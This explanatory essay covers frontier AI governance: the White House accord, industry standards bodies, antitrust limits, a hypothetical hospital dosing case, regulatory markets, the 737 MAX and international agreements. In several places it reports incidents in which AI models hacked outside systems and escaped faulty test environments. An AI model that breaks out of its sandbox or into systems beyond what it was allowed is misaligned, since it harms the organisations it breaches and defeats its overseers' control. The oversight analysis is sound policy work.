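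Five days after the plan became public, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

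1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including dangers from hacking, biology and chemistry. Companies should also ensure that models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these groups and makes sure the company acts on them.

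The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense, but it creates none.

Carrying out all four layers would be a real improvement for companies such as Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored very low on board oversight and internal audit. An independent committee could also make it harder for executives to ignore their own staff. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

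The accord has no deadline for setting up any of the layers and no penalty for companies that do nothing. It doesn't specify what qualifies an auditor, how much the auditor must see, or whether anyone will publish the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

A public promise can still have some legal force. If a company falsely told customers that independent auditors had checked its controls, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the statement as deceptive. The accord's vague wording makes such a case difficult, because a company could hire a small consultancy for a week and argue that it had kept its word.

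Meta and Nvidia signed this accord after their chief executives helped stall the plan for a public regulator. They may have changed their minds after the summer's hacking incidents, but the accord also requires much less of them. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the framework as a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

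### What an industry body could do well

An industry body would be most useful for sharing information. Models from Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems from faulty test environments that the same contractor, Irregular, had set up. A body like INPO could have told every developer about the fault as soon as one found it, and asked them all to search their records. Companies might report more near misses to such a body than to a prosecutor, as long as it didn't pass their secrets to rivals.

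An industry body, like a licensed verifier, could pay enough to hire good people and update its tests without waiting for a legislature. It could also borrow engineers from its members, as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does.

The law may also push the United States toward self-regulation. *Governing AI Without Agencies* argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies by making their rules easier to challenge and by ending judges' deference to their reading of the law. Federal policy also changes with each president, while states are passing different requirements. The article therefore predicts that self-regulatory organisations will become one of the main ways of governing AI in the near term. The forecast is plausible, but companies can come to rely on self-regulation even if it works badly.

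Responsible Care suggests where an AI body would struggle. Developers have good reason to help one another prevent model theft and sandbox escapes, because these can damage them directly. They have less reason to agree on costly measures against harms that fall mostly on others, such as lost jobs or biased decisions. A body that concentrated on incidents could do a lot of good and still neglect those wider harms.

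### Five questions about its design

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* sets out five problems for any body modelled on FINRA. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote it for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, nine days after Hassabis published his proposal. Vinh Nguyen was previously the NSA's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

| Question | Why it is hard | What they recommend |
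|---|---|---|
| Independence | A body that depends on the industry's money may go easy on it, as credit-rating agencies did | Keep standards, testing tools and evaluations separate, and pay for the standards with no industry money |
| National security | Its findings could be secrets, and spies would want its access to every developer's models | Agree beforehand who may see which findings, with a small cleared group to handle classified ones |
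| Legitimacy | Foreign governments and the public may not accept an American industry's judgement | Reserve seats for allies and public-interest groups, and protect funding for work on matters such as privacy |
| Access and talent | Companies decide what evaluators see, and employ most of the experts | Bind companies to several years of funding and access, and make evaluation a stable career |
| Measurement | Tests go out of date, and models change after certification | Certify procedures and continuous monitoring, and label early results as provisional |

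The proposed split in funding is sensible because writing standards is cheap compared with testing models. A government or a few foundations could afford the standards, while developers paid for shared testing tools and public-interest institutions did the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing an organisation that understands classified security research, such as RAND, with one that knows civil rights, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

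They consider this separation more reliable than putting enough outsiders on a board, and FINRA's recent request supports their view. In July they cited the public majority on FINRA's board as a protection against conflicts of interest, but by November FINRA wanted to end it. On paper, university review boards are weaker than FINRA's board with or without that majority, since the Common Rule requires only one member with no other tie to the institution. But a review board must refuse a study that fails the federal criteria, whereas a standards authority could lower its own criteria when members found them inconvenient.

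The companies' plan to do without the government makes some of these problems harder to solve. Some tests need classified knowledge, and officials would have to decide whether to share it with a private body. That body could secure access to models by contract and sue a member that refused to provide one. But companies would have to sign the contract first, and the most reckless developer has the least reason to sign.

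Nguyen and colleagues don't think these problems justify delay. They want a small coalition to design the body with the companies and the government. The coalition would include a research institution that understands defence, a civil-society group and specialists in measurement. It would be less able than the companies to write rules for its own benefit, but it would still have no authority to impose them.

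### Which companies the rules might shut out

In *Financial Crises Teach Us* (2026), written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Graham Steele argues that a self-regulatory organisation could be one part of AI regulation but never all of it. Steele, who worked on financial institutions at the Treasury under President Biden, thinks financial history shows that such bodies can do a narrow job while public officials remain in charge. He also worries that a hurried response to alarming news could lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

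The dispute over Nasdaq prices supports his warning. NASD had people who understood the market far better than most officials did. But the dealers who profited from wide price gaps had too much influence over its work, so more expertise would not have protected investors.

Smaller AI companies already feel excluded. On 13 September Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American AI companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dispute is over who writes the rules, who takes part and whose interests the rules protect. In August, Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller developers had a similar complaint about the unpublished federal framework, which officials had discussed at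 the White House with the industry's largest companies.

Gomez competes with the companies he criticises, but his concern is reasonable. Suppose the authority required $5 million of testing for each new model. Google could easily afford this, while a small developer might have to cancel its model. The rule could be justified if the small developer's model was just as dangerous as Google's, but it would be much harder to justify for a weaker model that happened to fall under a badly written definition.

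The authority could reduce this problem by basing its fees on revenue, basing its tests on a model's abilities, and giving smaller and open-source developers votes on its standards. None of these measures would force a developer to join. Expulsion from FINRA can close a brokerage because the law requires membership, but a company that left the AI authority could keep selling its models.

Other organisations could give developers the missing incentive to join the industry's authority and meet its standards. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that failed the authority's inspections, a large customer could buy only from members, and a government could make membership a condition of public contracts. Each of these measures would make the standards more effective, but would also make unfair standards more harmful to companies outside the authority.

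### When cooperation becomes collusion

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to raise prices or restrict what they produce. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hold back their best models for six months, customers would have fewer choices and might pay more. The companies' concern for safety might not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that companies cannot justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

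Sharing technical warnings carries much less antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A developer could probably tell its rivals how someone had got around a safeguard, as long as they did not also discuss prices or launch dates.

Common standards and tests help customers compare products, but competitors can also use them to keep a rival out. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited people to join a standards association and vote against plastic pipe at its annual meeting. They won the vote, but in 1988 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law could apply to their conduct. An AI authority that wrote its tests around its founders' methods could face a similar claim from an open-source developer.

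The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders made an unlawful agreement when they publicly supported slower development. The subscribers will need evidence of an agreement, because executives can say similar things in public without having made a deal. Their lawyers might look for it in the companies' private talks about a standards body, but discussing tests is not the same as agreeing to slow down.

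Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work did not have to wait for one. They could both be right. Altman's point applies well to shared tests and warnings, but a joint pause would carry much more legal risk.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would let companies share safety information without giving them general permission to cooperate. It would not fully protect them, because private customers can sue even when the government has no objection. A broad exemption would protect them better, but companies that meet to discuss delaying a model could easily start discussing how to protect their profits.

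The Defense Production Act already offers a compromise by letting the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence. Officials supervise the meetings, and companies that follow the approved agreement get a defence against antitrust claims. A similar arrangement for AI could be limited to agreed safety topics and expire unless the government renewed it.

FINRA's members have some protection from antitrust suits because the SEC supervises its rules, and courts have sometimes held that securities law displaces antitrust law where the two would conflict. The stalled White House plan might have offered AI companies similar protection. Without it, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI could probably share warnings and publish tests. But if it told its members to stop training, a power Hassabis wanted for his standards body, those that obeyed might have to defend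 themselves in court.

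## How would these bodies divide the work on one AI system?

A frontier developer may have to deal with its own safety committee, several agencies, an auditor and an insurer, each of which sees a different part of its work. An invented case makes the gaps between them easier to find. Tamarack, a Californian company, trains a frontier model with private money. It tests how well the model persuades people, uses it internally for research, and sells it to a hospital in Sacramento, where a wrong drug dose injures a patient. The rules are those of California and the US federal government in December 2026, except where another jurisdiction is involved.

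### Training and testing the model

Tamarack needs no outside approval for the training run. It is large enough for California's SB 53 to apply, but the law mainly holds the company to its own published safety framework. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

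Tamarack's safety committee could object to the training run, and its directors could stop it. An insurer or a cloud provider could set conditions, but only if Tamarack needed something from them. No public body is responsible for deciding whether the run should begin.

The company then has the model argue with 20,000 of its users about vaccines and taxes, and measures how many change their minds. The users know they are talking to an AI model but not that they are in an experiment. Tamarack has a legitimate reason for the test if it plans to sell in Europe, because signatories to the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act are supposed to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

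The Common Rule doesn't bind Tamarack, for the same reason it didn't bind Facebook. California's law on human experiments covers only medical ones. The answer could change if some users live in Maryland, which applies the federal standards to research on people regardless of who pays for it. A review board would then have to approve the study, and Maryland's attorney general could ask a court to stop it if Tamarack went ahead without approval. Tamarack's lawyers would probably reply that the study was product testing rather than research.

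Elsewhere, the Federal Trade Commission could investigate if Tamarack had misled its users, for example by promising not to experiment on them. It could demand records and go to court if Tamarack withheld them. But it would probably start investigating after the experiment was over, and nobody would have been required to consider the users' consent beforehand.

### Using it and selling it

Tamarack's researchers next use the model to write code and help design its successor. SB 53 covers this internal use by requiring the company to send a summary of the risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The office cannot order Tamarack to stop using the model, even if the summary describes serious risks.

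An embedded assessor would learn much more than the state does, but only if Tamarack invited one. Neither that assessor nor an auditor under the Illinois law could decide that the model was too dangerous to use in building the next one.

The Sacramento hospital buys the model to read patients' notes and suggest drug doses to doctors. Whether the FDA reviews it depends partly on a 2016 federal law, under which some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. Tamarack could argue that the model meets this condition because it explains every dose it suggests. The FDA could answer that these explanations may not show how the model arrived at the dose. If Tamarack is right, it can sell the model without FDA review. Otherwise it needs authorisation, and if it sells the model without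 it, the FDA can send a warning and ask a court to stop the sales.

The hospital's own committee is then the last body that can refuse the system. It could run the model on old records and compare the suggested doses with those pharmacists had approved, but the hospital largely decides how thorough this check is. The hospital's review board would probably not be involved, because using software to treat patients counts as care rather than research.

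### After the injury

A doctor accepts a dose ten times too high, and the patient's kidneys fail. California requires hospitals to report serious disability from a medication error to the state's Department of Public Health within five days of detecting it. The department can inspect and penalise the hospital, but it doesn't regulate Tamarack. The FDA requires injury reports about the software only if it is a medical device.

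The state office that receives AI incident reports may never hear about the patient, because a single dosing error is far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk, even if the same fault is present in 200 other hospitals.

The patient can sue the doctor and the hospital for negligence, and Tamarack for selling a defective product. California caps what health providers owe for pain and suffering, but the cap doesn't protect a software company, so her lawyers have a good reason to pursue Tamarack. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system acted autonomously. Tamarack can still blame the doctor for not noticing. If Tamarack refuses to hand over its records, the court can order it to and punish it for disobeying. Whether insurers pay depends on whether their policies exclude AI.

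Even if the patient wins, nobody has the job of finding out why the model made the mistake and warning the other hospitals.

### The six kinds of overseer compared

| Body | What it examines | When | Whom it protects | Source of its power | Who pays | Can it say no? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review board | Research on people | Before and during a study | The people studied | Federal rules, mostly tied to funding | The institution or the study's sponsor | Yes, to the study |
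| Company committee | Whatever the company refers to it | Any stage | The company, and the public if its mandate includes them | Company policy, or law in China | The company | Only if the company or the law lets it |
| Agency | What its statute covers | Mostly at release or later | The public | Law | Taxpayers, sometimes with industry fees | Some can, such as the FDA; testing institutes cannot |
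| Auditor | Claims, systems and practices | At intervals, or continuously if embedded | Those who rely on its report | A contract, sometimes backed by law | Usually the company | No, but it can publish or report a bad finding |
| Insurer | Risks it may have to pay for | Before cover starts, at renewal and after a claim | Itself and its customer | A contract | The company, through premiums | Yes, to the cover |
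| Industry body | Whether members follow shared rules | At intervals | Members' common interests, which may include public safety | Membership, sometimes backed by law | Members | Only if companies need to belong |

These bodies are also rarely required to tell one another what they find. In Tamarack's case, the health department could know about the injury, an auditor could know that the company's tests were weak, and an insurer could have seen a similar claim from another hospital. Each would have part of the explanation, and would often have promised to keep it confidential.

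### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose combining several of these roles, an idea they first published in 2019. Governments would set the results that AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to work out how. They argue that officials lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while the industry experts who write technical standards don't answer to voters.

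Every company covered by the scheme would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and switch later. The regulator could set requirements, monitor the company and collect fines, so it would have more power than an auditor or the independent verification organisations in most current bills. To keep its licence, it would have to show that its methods achieve the government's goals. Regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, because all would have met the same safety standard.

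Hadfield and Clark illustrate this division of work with the example of biological weapons. A government would set a date by which each frontier developer had to hire a licensed company to attack its models and look for weaknesses. A group of experts would license only companies whose tests justified high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make certain dangerous toxins. The experts would decide what "high confidence" required, and raise the requirement as methods improved.

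The approach looks better suited to Tamarack's hospital software than to preventing catastrophes. A government could set a maximum rate of serious dosing errors and know within a year which regulators' clients had exceeded it. For a catastrophe that has never happened, strict and lax regulators would have the same clean record, so the licensing experts would have to judge the regulators' methods. But the scheme exists because governments lack much of the technical skill this would require.

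Hadfield and Clark acknowledge other problems. If only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI, they may not provide enough business for several competing regulators. Regulators might also help their clients cheat to keep their business. They argue that a government could more easily watch five or ten regulators than a thousand companies, and that regulators would have a reason to expose cheating by their rivals. But they concede that the system won't work if the government is unwilling to pay for oversight or to revoke licences. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the companies choosing a regulator.

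It is difficult to pay regulators in a way that encourages good testing. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which companies see how much effort a regulator makes before deciding how safely to behave. Suppose good testing costs a regulator $1 million per developer, and the government pays it $3 million for each unsafe developer it catches. If the regulator tests well, the developers behave safely, so it catches nobody and loses the $1 million it spent on each. It therefore stops testing well, and the developers go back to taking risks.

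Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. With the same figures, a good regulator would keep $2 million per developer, while a careless one would risk getting nothing. The government would still need its own way to find out what the regulators had missed.

Private regulators would also need to hire people who understand frontier models, many of whom own shares in the companies that make them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests requiring these staff to sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the regulator's board, and limiting the proportion of staff from the industry. Strict limits would make a regulator more independent but could leave it with too few experts.

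*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that current plans for licensed verifiers focus on frontier models and catastrophic risks, with little on how people use AI in a particular setting. Tamarack's model could pass every test for weapons knowledge and still misread a drug chart.

### How delegation failed on the 737 MAX

The FAA, which regulates American aviation, has long relied on aircraft makers' employees to do some of its work, because it cannot afford enough engineers to check every part of every design. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees had authority to act on the FAA's behalf in checking that designs met its rules. Boeing paid them, and a few dozen FAA staff supervised them. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

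The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and could push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times stronger and let a single sensor trigger it. Boeing also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction.

Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical. According to Good Morning America, a congressional investigation concluded that this concealed important information from pilots and helped Boeing avoid closer FAA scrutiny and more pilot training. Pilots' manuals barely mentioned the software, and some of the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed didn't know that Boeing had strengthened it. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

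In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the Java Sea. The FAA told pilots how to respond and then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in similar circumstances in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 passengers and crew.

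*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on an 18-month investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure and about 600,000 pages of records. It blamed Boeing's engineering and secrecy, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* adds that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts.

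Democratic staff wrote the House report, and an earlier panel appointed by the Transportation Department was less critical, finding delegation sound in general. The two views are compatible because Boeing's employees could probably be trusted to check a familiar door hinge, but MCAS was a new and powerful system that their employer wanted to present as a minor change.

Congress changed the rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees whom a manufacturer chooses for this work, and it can fine companies that pressure them. Manufacturers must disclose more about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's instruction. Before the FAA delegates work on a new critical feature, it must examine the assumptions behind the feature, including those about how pilots will react.

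Boeing also rewrote MCAS to compare two sensors and to push the nose down only once each time it detects a problem. The FAA took over the final safety approval of each new 737 MAX and did not start returning part of that work to Boeing until September 2025. The reforms focused on design and did less to change how Boeing built its aircraft. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place.

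Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the original certification of the 737 MAX had followed the regulations. Illinois's AI audits could have a similar weakness, because they will also check compliance, and a compliant model can still be dangerous. Relying on old tests of an AI model is also risky because the model may have changed since then, as the plane's MCAS flight-control software did when Boeing strengthened it. The private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose would at least not be the company's own employees, but they would still depend on its fees.

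### When the model crosses a border

American courts can reach everyone in the Tamarack case. If the hospital had instead downloaded a free model from a foreign developer and run it on its own computers, there would have been no sale and perhaps no contract, and the developer might have no American property for a court to seize. The patient would have to rely on the hospital and its doctors for compensation. The FDA could still act against an American company that turned the model into a medical device, but it would struggle to make the foreign developer answer questions.

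The EU's AI Act covers foreign developers that put their models on the European market. A fine gives a developer reason to comply if it has European customers to lose, but much less reason if it gives the model away and earns its money elsewhere.

Withdrawing a downloadable model is harder still. Its developer can stop offering it but cannot delete copies that users already have, and users can remove the safeguards. A regulator that wants to keep a model out of circulation therefore has to act before the developer publishes it. Open release also has a benefit, because outside researchers can study the model without the developer's permission. Hadfield and Clark accept that open models would need tools beyond their proposal.

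People who want a global overseer for AI often suggest copying the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Countries declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check that nobody has diverted it to weapons. They look for quantities as small as eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. If a country breaks its agreement, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council.

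Inspectors could count AI chips in large data centres in a similar way, which would help them find big training runs. But they couldn't account for every copy of a model, and the same chips can train a weather model or a hacking agent. The IAEA also depends on governments' consent. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later. The agency also doesn't license power stations, because national regulators do that. An AI agency modelled on it would therefore have done little for the patient in Sacramento.

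Governments have so far chosen looser agreements. On 9 November 2026 leaders and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The US, China, Google and Meta are not on the list. French President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by 23 November.

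The developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, where the law left Tamarack mostly unregulated. They also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives a reluctant company plenty of room to limit it. Governments recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, and promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The declaration sets no deadlines or penalties. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power.

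Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree on a global framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) says he wants it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot afford to put these into practice. He wanted the framework within a year and called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

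The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Those industries took decades to earn that trust, and the main treaty behind the IAEA's inspections came into force 13 years after the agency was founded. A year might be enough to agree on a format for incident reports, but it is very unlikely to be enough to get inspectors the right to enter an American or Chinese laboratory. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December.

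Countries without frontier developers have some power as customers. Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they can sell in a market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the summit that her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency, as a condition of buying it. Barbados might be too small to get such terms alone, but a group of countries buying together could insist on them. The condition would work for a model that runs on its developer's computers, but it would not stop someone in Barbados from using a copy they had already downloaded.
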